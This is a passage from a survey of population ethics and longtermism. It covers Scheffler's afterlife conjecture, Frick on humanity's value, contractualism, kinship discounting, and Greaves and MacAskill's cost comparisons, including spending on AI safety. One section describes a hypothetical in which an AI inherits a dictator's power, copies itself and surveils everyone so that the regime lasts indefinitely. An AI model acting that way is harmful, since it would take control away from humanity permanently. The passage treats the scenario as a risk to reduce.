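A pandemic brings its victims no benefit, so living people need only decide whether preventing one is worth the money. Superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, carries a risk of death but also a chance of more than a thousand extra years of life. Delaying it could deprive living people of those years, a far greater loss than money, so they can rationally accept a risk that they would pay a great deal to remove if it came with no benefit.

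The two calculations are compatible. In Bostrom's model with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the life expectancy of people now alive rises from 774 years to about 910 if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year instead of 5. Someone who wants an early launch for selfish reasons should therefore be eager to pay for safety research, though they would disagree with a total utilitarian about how long to wait for the results.

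Shulman and Thornley also measure benefits differently from Bostrom. They value safety by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, so the results reflect any reluctance people have to gamble with their lives. Bostrom mostly adds up years of life and then adjusts for risk aversion. If people are as unwilling to gamble as Häggström supposes, a method based on their choices would favor much more caution. But the government's price for a life applies only to small risks, so nobody can infer from it what people would accept for a one-in-three chance of death.

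People may not contribute to preventing extinction even when prevention is clearly in everyone's interest, because each person who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the burden and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) adds that selfish people respond to the risk of extinction as they do to the risk of their own death, by becoming more impatient. If they think the world may end soon, they have less reason to invest in anything that brings benefits later, including prevention. Caring about descendants does not remove this effect, because having children lets a family line survive one person's death but not everyone's.

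Concern only for the living also gives less weight to later risks. Lewis points out that a presentist has more reason to reduce next year's risk than to reduce the same risk ten years later, when some of the people who count will have died. If a bomb were set to explode in a thousand years, a presentist would have no reason to defuse it unless living people cared about its victims. A necessitarian could object to leaving the bomb in place on behalf of any victims who would exist whatever we do, but after a thousand years there may be no such people.

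## From 2013: Scheffler, Frick and the future as part of what we value now

A presentist would leave the thousand-year bomb alone unless living people cared about its victims. Samuel Scheffler thinks living people care about the future far more than they realise. In *The Afterlife* (2012), a pair of lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argued that much of what we value now depends on other people living after us. By "afterlife" he means the lives of those other people, not personal survival after death, which he doesn't believe in.

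### An asteroid after your death

Scheffler asks us to suppose that we will live a normal span, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. Few people would say this was no concern of theirs, even though they wouldn't live to see it. Scheffler also doubts that many would try to work out whether ending all torture would make up for ending all joy. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences and more than getting the best consequences, whatever those are, and that valuing something normally means wanting it to last.

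He then asks what people would still think worth doing. A cancer researcher would probably lose motivation, because a cure may be decades away and its value lies mainly in the many people it would help over a long period. People would probably be less keen to have children or reform institutions. Scheffler is less sure about historians and novelists, who would still have readers for a while.

Scheffler accepts the seemingly obvious point that nobody pursues a goal they can't reach, but he finds it surprising that a researcher works cheerfully towards a cure she knows she probably won't live to see. Her work would seem pointless to her if everyone else were about to die, even though the prospect of her own death doesn't make it seem so.

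The asteroid also kills the people we love, which might explain most of our dismay. So Scheffler turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. As in the childless ending, humanity dies out without anyone dying early, but here nobody chose it. Most people in the novel sink into apathy, and the government opens pornography shops to keep up interest in sex in case fertility returns.

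Scheffler's "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would see less reason to do many of the things they now do, and would care less about them. He makes exceptions for relief from severe pain, which would matter as much as ever, and for friendship, which would probably keep much of its importance. A trivial goal, such as putting a hotel on a Monopoly square, would matter as little as it does now.

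Scheffler's conclusion about selfishness is that, in some respects, the arrival of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will be dead before long, and world leaders do not hold crisis meetings about it, yet we would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe. In a passage quoted in the John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, he says that if this conclusion surprises us, the main reason is that we have overestimated our self-sufficiency.

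Ernest Partridge had made a similar argument in his 1981 essay "Why Care About the Future?" He imagined astronomers discovering that the sun would destroy all life in two hundred years, and thought the news would trouble even people who had nothing to fear for themselves or their children. He explained this by a need for "self-transcendence", which means belonging to and contributing to something that will outlast us. Partridge thought that people who lack this concern are alienated and lead poorer lives. Scheffler relies less on a theory of healthy psychology and more on what it is to value something.

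Both arguments rest on guesses about how people would react, as Scheffler admits. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues are a reason for some caution, since about a third of participants did not call extinction bad.

### If everyone is going to die anyway

We already live with the knowledge that we will die, so perhaps we could get used to the end of humanity too. James's characters may despair because they grew up expecting posterity and then lost it, just as we might if we had expected to live for ever and learned the truth at forty. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would escape this despair, and thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the outset. Neither side has evidence from an actual last generation.

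Even if Scheffler is right about that, his conclusion about selfishness may not follow. People choose careers and have children knowing roughly how long they have to live, but nobody has had to plan a life around the end of the species. Our calm about dying may therefore show how well we have adapted to it, and little about what we care about most. This objection does not undermine the afterlife conjecture itself. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* argues that demoralisation in the face of doomsday is understandable whatever you feel about your own death, because it is a response to a different catastrophe.

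A more selfish explanation is that the youngest people would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that we would still find the prospect dreadful even if robots could look after them.

Humanity is mortal too. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the young Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. If our activities need a future, it is not obvious why he is wrong. Scheffler says we need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after us, but we don't insist that it be immortal. He isn't sure we have a reason to draw the line there, and he suspects we don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

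A better answer is available for many projects. A cure for cancer that helps people for five thousand years has done what its discoverers wanted, whatever later happens to the sun. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, had already disputed the claim that our efforts are pointless if humanity will cease to exist. But if our projects need only a few thousand years, they give us little reason to care about the rest of Parfit's billion. The argument does apply again later, since people living in the year 7000 will presumably have projects of their own and will want successors too. James Lenman, whom Scheffler cites, holds a similar view. He thinks that since humans must die out eventually, it makes no impersonal difference whether they do so sooner or later, but that each generation has its own reasons to prefer later.

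### Needing a future, wanting one, and its being valuable

Scheffler separates the claim that things would matter less *to us* without an afterlife from the claim that they would really be worth less. The conjecture directly supports only the first, but he adds that we seem to believe the second as well. Suppose a powerful being offered people in the infertile world a choice: it would either restore their fertility or give them a drug that made them falsely believe it had been restored. They would not think these equally good, so they must think the value of what they do depends on later people actually existing.

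They could be mistaken about that. *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* (2018) grants that people would react much as Scheffler describes, and asks how they ought to react. Gray (2017), in *Scheffler's "Afterlife Conjecture" is Not That Compelling*, suggests that value and meaning might survive both of Scheffler's scenarios. Scheffler himself is unsure about intellectual work. Understanding quantum mechanics might be just as worthwhile with nobody to pass it on to, even if physicists could no longer feel that it was. Someone who loses a long-term project may still have as good a life as before if she can find enough other projects that don't depend on humanity having a future, though she could reasonably regret that humanity was ending.

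Three different claims are easily run together here:

- Many of our projects need a future in order to be worth doing.
- Valuing things commits us to wanting them to continue, and so to wanting people who will continue them.
- The future is valuable whether or not anyone now cares about it.

If our reason to want a future is only that our projects need one, we could lose that reason by changing our projects, as a seismic engineer might by taking up chess. The claim that valuing something involves wanting it to last is stronger. Someone who loves choral singing wants there to be choirs after she is dead, even if her own singing would be no worse without them. She wants this only because she loves singing, not because she gains anything from it, and a person who valued nothing that could outlast him would not share her reason.

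We can test whether we also believe that the future is valuable apart from our concern by imagining that the government in James's novel invents a pill that stops people minding about posterity and lets them enjoy their gardens. If demoralisation were the whole problem, the pill would cure it completely. Many of us would refuse the pill, and feel that it hid the problem without solving it. Our refusal is weaker evidence for independent value than it seems, because a father would also refuse a pill that made him stop loving his daughter, and his love is enough to explain why.

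For Scheffler, our reasons depend on the present in that they come from attachments people now have. But he no more treats the future as a mere means to present satisfaction than the father treats his daughter as one.

### Four reasons, and people who have none of them

In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler looked for reasons to care about future generations that don't depend on beneficence. Reasons of interest arise because the value of our activities depends on humanity's survival. Reasons of love arise because we love humanity and find the prospect of its destruction distressing, as we would if it were a person we loved. Reasons of valuation come from the other things we value that would vanish with humanity, such as graceful dancing, hilarious jokes and acts of kindness. Reasons of reciprocity arise because we and later generations depend on each other.

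Greaves objects that much of this describes our concern without justifying it. Someone who asks why we should worry about future generations, and hears that we love humanity, may still ask why we should love humanity. She grants that the approach has a practical advantage, because people who discover they already care may act on that concern.

She criticizes reasons of interest more strongly. On a natural reading they are selfish, which she finds somewhat grotesque given what is at stake. She takes 10¹⁶ as a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people, so raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent would mean the loss of a billion lives in expectation. Compared with that, it seems odd to be moved by the fact that someone cycling to work feels better about their life if there will be people after them.

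Scheffler rejects the selfish reading, on which later people matter to us solely because we have an interest in their survival. He says we have that interest partly because they matter to us. Greaves replies that reasons of interest then add nothing to reasons of love and valuation. She also doubts that our lives are more valuable because later people exist, and that it is healthy to need them to exist. She suggests that we might do better to appreciate what is good here and now.

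In her view, the most likely explanation is that future generations matter, that we recognise this, and that our love of humanity grows out of that recognition. Scheffler's account would then be much closer to the utilitarian one than he thinks. But this doesn't seem to follow. A utilitarian who learned that the future would contain 10¹⁷ happy people rather than 10¹⁶ would think it about ten times better. Someone who loves humanity, or choral singing, wants it to continue and go well, but may have no view about how many people that involves.

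Greaves's complaint about justification is harder to answer, and it matters most for people who don't care about future generations. Scheffler says that his "we" covers himself and whoever shares his attitudes. James's novel includes a few people whose lack of imagination, or egotism, protects them from the general despair. If a whole generation were like that, and had only short-term projects, Scheffler's account would give its members little reason to mind being the last. We could call them shallow, or agree with Partridge that they were missing something, but they might be content.

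A generation that came to despise humanity would be a harder case for Scheffler, since its attachments would seem to favour ending the species. He could say that its members were wrong to despise humanity. But then humanity must deserve a different response, and their own attitudes cannot make that true.

### Frick: a reason to keep humanity going

Johann Frick (2017) supplies that further claim in *On the survival of humanity*. He argues that humanity has final value, and that the appropriate response to this value is to try to sustain humanity into the future. He cannot object to extinction as Sidgwick did, because he doesn't think we have a reason to create happy people for their own sake. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* explains that, on Frick's view, humanity is like a wonder of nature, a great work of art or a culture. Each is valuable for its own sake, and someone who responds to it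 properly will be disposed to ensure that it survives.

The comparison with a species shows why this is not a reason to maximise. If tigers are valuable as a species, we have a reason to keep them from dying out. Ten thousand tigers may be safer from extinction than five thousand, but once the species is secure, we have no reason of the same kind to want a million. Likewise, twenty billion people are not twice as much humanity as ten billion, so Frick's reason is not a reason to prefer two trillion people at level 1 to ten billion at level 100. Nor does it give any couple a duty to have a child, so long as enough other people are having them. It is still a reason against the childless ending, and it applies even to people who feel nothing for humanity, just as someone with no ear for music has a reason not to burn the last copy of Bach's scores.

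It is less clear why humanity should have this value, but one answer is that it comes from something humans do. Hans Jonas, whom Torres discusses, thought that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility, and so are the "foothold for a moral universe in the physical world". Owen Clifton, in a paper described by Queen's University, considers whether the value of rational activity could explain what is bad about extinction. On answers like these, the biological species may matter only because humans do these things, which raises the question of whether other beings could do them instead.

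Clifton also objects that the utilitarian view cannot explain why losing a utopian future matters terribly but losing a dystopian one does not. For example, a dystopia of 100 billion people at welfare level 5 has a total of 500 billion, while a utopia of one billion people at level 100 has a total of only 100 billion. Frick's view also seems to need supplementing to explain this, since humanity survives in the dystopia and its final value presumably does too.

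*Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues that if the final value of humanity is separate from the welfare of the people in it, the two will inevitably conflict in some cases. Suppose humanity can continue only through a trillion people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing, at level −0.01. If final value carries any real weight, it could outweigh some amount of misery, and then we ought to create people whose lives are bad for them for the sake of humanity's value. A defender could say that humanity is worth preserving only while human lives are good. This is plausible, but it makes humanity's value look much less like a painting's, since a painting is no worse when its owners are unhappy.

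Greedy neutrality is another problem for the view, because the neutral lives that come with survival could cancel humanity's final value, just as Mogensen thinks they could cancel the value of science or art. Frick discusses Broome's version of this objection. One reply is that we have reason to sustain humanity because that is the proper response to something valuable, whether or not the resulting world is better. Someone who gives this reply can explain why we ought to prevent extinction, but needs a further argument to show that a world without us would be worse.

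### Extinction that nobody could object to

Frick's reason is not tied to any particular person, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism leaves out such reasons when it explains what we owe to each other. On his theory, roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and people may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for someone in their position.

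Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What’s wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer or die, and involve various psychological traumas. She argues that contractualists can count only the harm and trauma to existing people, because those who will never be born cannot reject anything and the end of civilisation is not as such a burden on any individual. On this view, if a principle permitting extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people now alive, nobody could reasonably reject it, and the extinction would not be wrong.

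This is close to Narveson's conclusion, but it takes account of what Scheffler describes. Suppose someone releases a virus that painlessly sterilises everyone. The people who wanted children have a strong complaint, and so does anyone whose life's work has lost its point. In the childless ending, people choose not to have children, so they can't complain of sterility. A few of them might still be heartbroken that everyone else has made the same choice. To show that the others act wrongly, they would have to show that their grief is a heavier burden than having to bear and raise a child one doesn't want, which it very probably isn't.

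Under contractualism, letting humanity end is not wrong if nobody is heartbroken by it. This conclusion follows fairly directly from what the theory counts as an objection, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks wrongness can have other sources. It also doesn't settle whether humanity's end would be bad. A contractualist could agree with Frick that something of great value would be lost, while holding that the loss would wrong no one.

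Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to Frick and Finneron-Burns, who both deny that extinction is wrong because it prevents people with good lives from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek trace this denial to an assumption the two share about merely possible people. If possible people had claims to exist, the case against extinction would be very strong. But every couple who stopped at two children would then have disregarded somebody's claim. Results like this led Narveson to deny that possible people have such claims.

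### Nearer descendants first

Attachment can also be a reason to favour some later people over others. Most of us think parents may put their own children before strangers. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, asks whether a generation may likewise put its near descendants before its remote ones. He calls this "discounting for kinship". Earlier writers such as Golding and Passmore appealed to fading fellowship and affection, but Mogensen considers whether partiality can justify the pure time preference that economists use.

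His reasons are agent-relative, meaning they depend on who is acting. A death in the year 3000 would be no less bad than a death today, and a visitor from another planet would have no reason to discount it, but we might have a reason because people alive today are our closer kin. This view fits Arrow's worry about sacrifice better than the claim that later lives are worth less.

Suppose, though, that I as an individual weight people by the share of my genes they inherit, so that a child counts for a half, a grandchild for a quarter, and so on. If everyone has two children, I have two children, four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, and each generation gets the same total weight. I would favour my daughter over any one great-grandchild, but I'd have no reason to favour her generation over a later one. Many of the people a policy affects are also not related to me.

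Mogensen acknowledges several limitations of discounting for kinship, but argues that they mostly don't apply when a decision concerns the whole global community, as with climate change. People now alive are collectively the parents of the next generation and the remote ancestors of later ones. According to Lloyd's (2021) summary of the argument in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, members of the global community have a stronger duty as a group to care for closer kin than for more distant descendants.

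How much this matters depends on how fast the duty weakens. The figures below assume 25 years to a generation.

| Fall in weight per generation | Equivalent yearly rate | Lives in 1,000 years that count as much as one now |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 68 |
| 25% | 1.2% | about 100,000 |
| 50% | 2.8% | about 1.1 trillion |

The idea of kinship doesn't single out any one of these rows. Partiality also has limits in ordinary life. I may buy a present for my own child and not for a stranger's, but I may not poison the stranger's child to pay for it. Even if we may do more for our grandchildren than for people in the year 3000, it doesn't follow that we may bury leaking drums under those people for our grandchildren's benefit.

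Lloyd wants a different basis for discounting. He points out that Mogensen treats time only as a rough stand-in for kinship, but leaves a full critique to later work. His own view, Robust Temporalism, is that closeness in time itself strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he has asked think she should save the 5,000. The potential victims may all be strangers to her, so her family ties need not explain the judgement.

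Critics say that we discount distant people because we imagine them less vividly. Lloyd replies that 5,000 strangers today are about as hard to picture as 6,000 strangers later, especially if we assume that little will change in the meantime. Uncertainty is harder to rule out as an explanation, because over seventy years the missile might fail or someone else might disarm it, and people may allow for this even when asked not to.

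Lloyd also re-examines a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that opponents of discounting often cite. In it, 64 per cent of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years would be as bad as one next year. Lloyd points out that they may have been judging how bad the deaths are, not whom we should save first. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives now, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year.

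But Lloyd does not think the rate should stay constant. He argues that discounting is plausible only if the weight we give to later people levels off above zero, much as we owe strangers less than our families but still owe them something. If the weight levelled off at one-hundredth of a present person's, Greaves's 10¹⁶ future people would still count for at least as much as 100 trillion people alive today.

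## From 2019: whether the long run takes priority if extra lives count for nothing

Strong longtermism depends on the idea that even a small weight for each distant person adds up to a great deal if there are enough of them. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the far future would take priority even if adding happy people to the world were worth nothing, because we can also improve lives in a future that will be populous anyway. Their 2019 draft had relied mainly on improvements of that kind. Critics often assume that strong longtermism also depends on the total view, because the largest numbers come from people who will exist only if humanity survives.

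### What $100 buys

Their main claim is axiological. They say that in the most important decisions we face, any option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good after the next century or so than during it. They have in mind decisions about how to spend money on doing good and which career to choose.

Their benchmark is insecticide-treated bed nets, which save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. To compare this with spending on the far future, they need to estimate how many people will live. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. Settling the Milky Way would allow 10³⁶, so even a 0.01 per cent chance of doing so adds 10³² to the expected number. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, but they also try two much lower ones. The table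 gives the value of $100 in lives saved or added.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the AI figure beats bed nets on the lowest estimate, and it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would cut that risk by a hundredth, or one in 100,000. At that rate, $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. They admit that no hard data support these figures.

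Greaves and MacAskill also admit that it may be a mistake to let such tiny probabilities decide what we do. A government that spends $1 billion to remove a risk of one in 100,000 doesn't seem fanatical, since people wear seat belts to avoid smaller risks. They are less sure about an individual donor, who might change the risk by only one in ten billion. They concede that even a modest pure time preference would defeat the argument.

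### A dictatorship that never ends

The asteroid and pandemic figures count people who would otherwise never exist, so they matter little to someone who gives extra lives no weight. But some AI catastrophes would leave a large population alive. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian state that builds superintelligence first and uses it to take over the world. Before he dies, its leader hands power to an AI that shares his goals. The AI doesn't age, can copy itself, and can watch everyone, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does. Vast numbers of people would live with or without the regime, and preventing it would make their lives better without adding to their number.

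The figures in the table don't apply to this case, because they treat a catastrophe as the loss of all future lives. A rough check suggests that the conclusion might still hold. Suppose that $100 lowers the chance of such a regime by one in a trillion, that 10¹⁴ people will live in the far future either way, and that each would be 10 levels better off without the regime. The expected gain is 1,000 levels. If saving a life with bed nets adds 40 levels, $100 of bed nets adds one level. Even if only a hundredth of the danger from AI took this form, $100 spent on reducing that danger would do ten times as much good as $100 spent on bed nets.

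### Better lives for different people

As in Depletion, the choice affects who will exist. After a few generations, nobody living under the regime would have existed without it. Preventing it would therefore be better for its earliest victims, but for hardly any of the 10¹⁴ people.

Presentists and necessitarians therefore give almost no weight to the improvement. Many narrow views imply that the two futures are incomparable because they contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this implication makes narrow views implausible. Wide views such as Meacham's pair the people in one future with those in the other, and tend to agree with the total view about such a catastrophe.

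So the fallback broadens the appeal of longtermism. It replaces the claim that extra happy lives make the world better with Parfit's much more popular claim that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they live worse lives. But it gives someone like Schwartz, who rejects Parfit's claim, no reason to accept longtermism.

Even those who accept it may doubt that we have a duty to bring about the better future. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we do because so much is at stake. They think we ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, and no serious moral constraint forbids it. They add that if non-identity cancelled this duty, it would also cancel most of the duty to fight climate change, because most of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy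 will change who those people are.

### Jones in the transmitter room

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts that the option with the better long-run future would be better, but doubts that we must choose it. He first attacks what he calls the Stakes Principle, a simpler version of the argument from the 2019 draft. Under this principle, when enough value is at stake, our usual permissions and constraints become insignificant, and we ought to do whatever is best.

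His counterexample comes from Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. We can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we ought to free him no matter how many viewers would miss the match.

Mogensen doubts one possible defence of the principle, that freeing Jones is also the better outcome no matter how large the audience. It would be better to leave Jones in pain if that spared a large crowd a pain only slightly less intense, and better still to spare a larger crowd a slightly milder pain. Enough of these steps lead down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, then leaving Jones in pain is better when the audience is large enough.

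The same steps don't show that we *ought* to leave him there, because "ought to do this rather than that" is not transitive. For example, we ought to divert a runaway train from five people rather than let it kill them, even though diverting it will kill one other person. We ought to let the train kill the five rather than push that one person into its path, which would stop it but leave her with a life barely worth living. Yet if the only choice were between diverting the train and pushing her, it would be absurd to insist on killing her, since pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

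If this is right, no amount of value guarantees a duty on its own. The later version of Greaves and MacAskill's principle makes exceptions for constraints and sacrifices, but it seems open to the same objection, because leaving Jones alone breaks no obvious constraint and we would not be freeing him for our own sake.

### May Hiroko have the child now?

Mogensen thinks non-identity is the main obstacle to a duty. His example is Hiroko, who can conceive now and have a child who will be blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will be sighted. He assumes that blindness lowers welfare, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. He suggests that it would be better for Hiroko to wait, but she doesn't have to.

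He supports this with two easier choices. If her only alternative were to have no child, she could permissibly have the blind child. If she could have only the sighted child or none, she could permissibly have none. It would then be surprising if she were not permitted to have the blind child rather than the sighted one. Mogensen admits that permissions don't always combine in this way. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to your life, and you may play video games rather than take that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. This is because saving a stranger's life can justify breaking the date even though you aren't required to risk your own life to do it. He finds no comparable explanation for Hiroko's case. Frick's selection requirement would supply one, if we can believe it.

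Hiroko's choice involves only one child, whereas the long run involves trillions of people. Mogensen answers that if Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, she may do so every time she faces the choice, and may resolve in advance to do so. With enough repetitions, the difference in value grows as large as we like. The inference from one choice to all of them is probably the weakest step in his argument. We may turn down any particular appeal for charity, but it doesn't follow that we may resolve to turn down every appeal for the rest of our lives.

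He also points out that people's intuitions depend on what they consider normal. Many of us think Hiroko should wait to avoid having a blind child, but few think she would have to wait for a child with better eyesight than anyone has now. Later generations will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their lives is usually more like the second case. That seems right about ordinary progress, but the subjects of a permanent dictatorship could easily be worse off than we are.

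Mogensen proposes what he calls the Non-Requiring View to explain how the best option can be optional. Like Pummer's theory, it holds that the goodness of an extra life can justify creating that life but never require us to. In its fuller version, misery still gives us a requiring reason not to create a life. One person's happy life can also help to justify creating another's miserable one, so we may let humanity continue even though some miserable people are bound to be born.

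The requiring reason against misery limits how far the view excuses us from working for the far future. If billions of the dictator's subjects would have lives worse than nothing, their misery is a requiring reason to stop him, unless the happiness of his other subjects is enough to justify that misery.

### What a critic has to give up

Many critics, unlike Mogensen, dispute which future is better. They say longtermism is false on philosophical grounds, regardless of how many people will live or how much we can do for them. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) works out what else these critics must reject.

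They must at least deny what he calls In-Principle Longtermism. Suppose we can either benefit everyone alive for certain or take a chance of no more than 1 in 1,000 of giving future people better lives, where success would also change who those people are. In-Principle Longtermism is only the claim that the gamble is better in some possible case of this kind.

Wilkinson begins with cases that involve no risk. In this small version of one, Ann is alive now and everyone else lives later. A life at level 90 is great, and a life at level 50 is acceptable.

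| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present first | 90 | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Future first | 50 | – | – | 90 | 90 | – |
| Reshuffle | 90 | 90 | 50 | – | – | – |
| Detour | – | 90 | – | 50 | – | 50 |

Future first and Reshuffle each contain two people at 90 and one at 50, so they are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. Reshuffle contains the same people as Present first, but Ben is better off and nobody is worse off, so Reshuffle is better than Present first. If "at least as good as" is transitive, Future first is better than Present first.

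A person-affecting critic will say that it matters who has which life. Wilkinson therefore gives a second argument, which assumes only that any two outcomes with the same number of people are comparable. The critic says that Future first is no better than Present first, because Ann is the only person in both and she does worse in Future first. When the shared person lives shouldn't matter, so the critic must apply the same reasoning to other pairs. Dee is the only person in both Future first and Detour, and she does worse in Detour, so Detour is no better than Future first. By the same reasoning about Ben, Present first is no better than Detour.

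The outcomes therefore form a loop in which each is no better than the next, so if they are all comparable, they must be equally good. If Cal is then raised from 50 to 90 in Present first, that outcome becomes better than it was, and so better than Detour. But Ben is still the only person who exists in both, and he still does worse in Present first, so the critic must also say that Present first is no better than Detour. To avoid the contradiction, the critic must deny either that the outcomes are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, or that an outcome is better if the same people exist and some gain while none lose.

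Defenders of narrow views can deny comparability with little difficulty, since many already do. Wilkinson's result is a bigger problem for a critic who says outright that benefiting the living is *better*. If the critic applies that verdict to every pair of the three outcomes, the first is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first.

Critics might accept that Future first is better but refuse to gamble on it. Suppose each future person can have either level 50.03 for certain, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of 90 and otherwise 50. The gamble gives each person an expected level of 50.04, and the same people exist either way, so it looks better for everyone it affects. If a certain gain of 0.03 for many future people is better than the same gain for the living, the gamble must be better too. A critic could reply that people may reasonably prefer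 certainty, but to block every argument of this kind, the critic must hold that at some point no gain, however large, makes up for an arbitrarily small drop in its probability.

Another argument starts from the idea that how we rank our options shouldn't depend on unrelated events, such as how well people lived in ancient Egypt. With a few other assumptions, this idea again leads to In-Principle Longtermism, without requiring a prior judgment about Future first.

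Wilkinson extends most of these results to cases in which the better future also has more people in it. He adds the assumption that including one extra person with an excellent life doesn't turn an improvement into a change for the worse, even if it doesn't make the outcome better. The results therefore support measures that both improve the future and make extinction less likely, but they don't show that survival has any value if it would bring only more people and not better lives.

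In-Principle Longtermism is also a weak claim. In the example, each living person gives up only 0.03 of a level. Someone can accept that this trade is worth making and still think no real charity offers anything like it. Wilkinson concludes that critics should argue about the facts.

### Aliens, long lives and copies

In 2019 Carl Shulman argued that necessitarians can't easily ignore the far future, even though almost everyone in it seems to owe their existence to what we do now. There may be astronomical numbers of people who will exist whatever we do, and even a small probability of this could dominate a necessitarian's calculations.

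Some of them could be us, if medicine can halt ageing, a possibility Bostrom raised in 2003. Others could be aliens. Nothing we do can affect a planet a million light years away for at least a million years, so everyone conceived there before then will exist whatever we do. Shulman suggests that as our influence spreads outwards, it could eventually reach hundreds of billions of stars in a single century.

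The fragility of identity limits how much this helps. Our choice today slightly changes the light and radio waves that leave Earth. If even that is enough to disturb conceptions on the distant planet, no more necessary people will come into existence there once it arrives. To benefit those already alive, something more useful has to reach them before they die. If they live for 100 years, it must leave Earth within about 100 years of our choice, since it cannot travel faster than light. If they live for 10,000 years, our descendants have 10,000 years to send it. The argument therefore works only if there are aliens who live a very long time and can gain from hearing from us.

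Shulman's third possibility is that people might divide, perhaps by copying their minds into computers. This raises the puzzle about Lefty and Righty on a much larger scale. If every copy counts as a continuation of someone alive today, the number of people who count could grow without limit, and they would count even if our choices changed who is conceived. If a person who divides dies, the copies are new people and a necessitarian can ignore them.

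Long lives and copies would matter to a presentist as well, but aliens not yet born would not. A necessitarian persuaded by the argument about aliens would have an odd reason to protect civilisation, because our descendants would matter only as a means of helping strangers in other galaxies. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt necessitarianism.

### If the survivors never rebuild

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, includes both supporters and critics of these arguments. In one chapter, *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, first published as a working paper, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that extra good lives add value but dispute what follows from this. They question Parfit's claim that losing the last 1 per cent of humanity would be far worse than losing the first 99 per cent. His claim assumes that the survivors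 would eventually restore the population.

Economists' models of fertility don't guarantee that a population recovers from a loss. If family size depends on social norms, a population cut in half stays half as large as it would have been. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, a loss of people raises wages, which makes time spent on children more expensive, so the long-run loss can be proportionally larger than the original one. Only the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population, clearly implies recovery. But in that model we could also raise the population permanently by permanently increasing the supply of resources, so preventing extinction is again not the only way to have a lasting effect on population.

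Suppose a war kills 99 per cent of people and destroys 99 per cent of factories, farmland and other resources. Wages and wealth per person would stay about the same, so in these models the survivors have no economic reason to have larger families. If every later generation is then a hundredth of its former size, the war has already destroyed 99 per cent of humanity's future, and killing the survivors would destroy only the last 1 per cent. On these assumptions, the majority who disagreed with Parfit were right even by the total view.

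Alexandrie and Eden also describe a way to increase the population permanently. A donor could save a life with bed nets for about $5,000 and add about $40,000 of capital so that wealth per person doesn't fall. If this made every later generation proportionally larger, $100 would add about 275 billion lives, on the estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. That is over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, but below their figure for AI. The calculation assumes that today's fertility patterns last almost indefinitely, and Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking it literally.

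Their general method for comparing risks also assumes that governments already divide their spending in the way that best protects people now alive. If Shulman and Thornley are right that governments neglect cheap ways of preventing catastrophes, there may still be unusually good opportunities to reduce extinction risk. Neither side of the comparison is relevant to someone who gives extra lives no weight, because for them a permanently smaller population is no worse except for the deaths that caused it.

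### Harms and complaints

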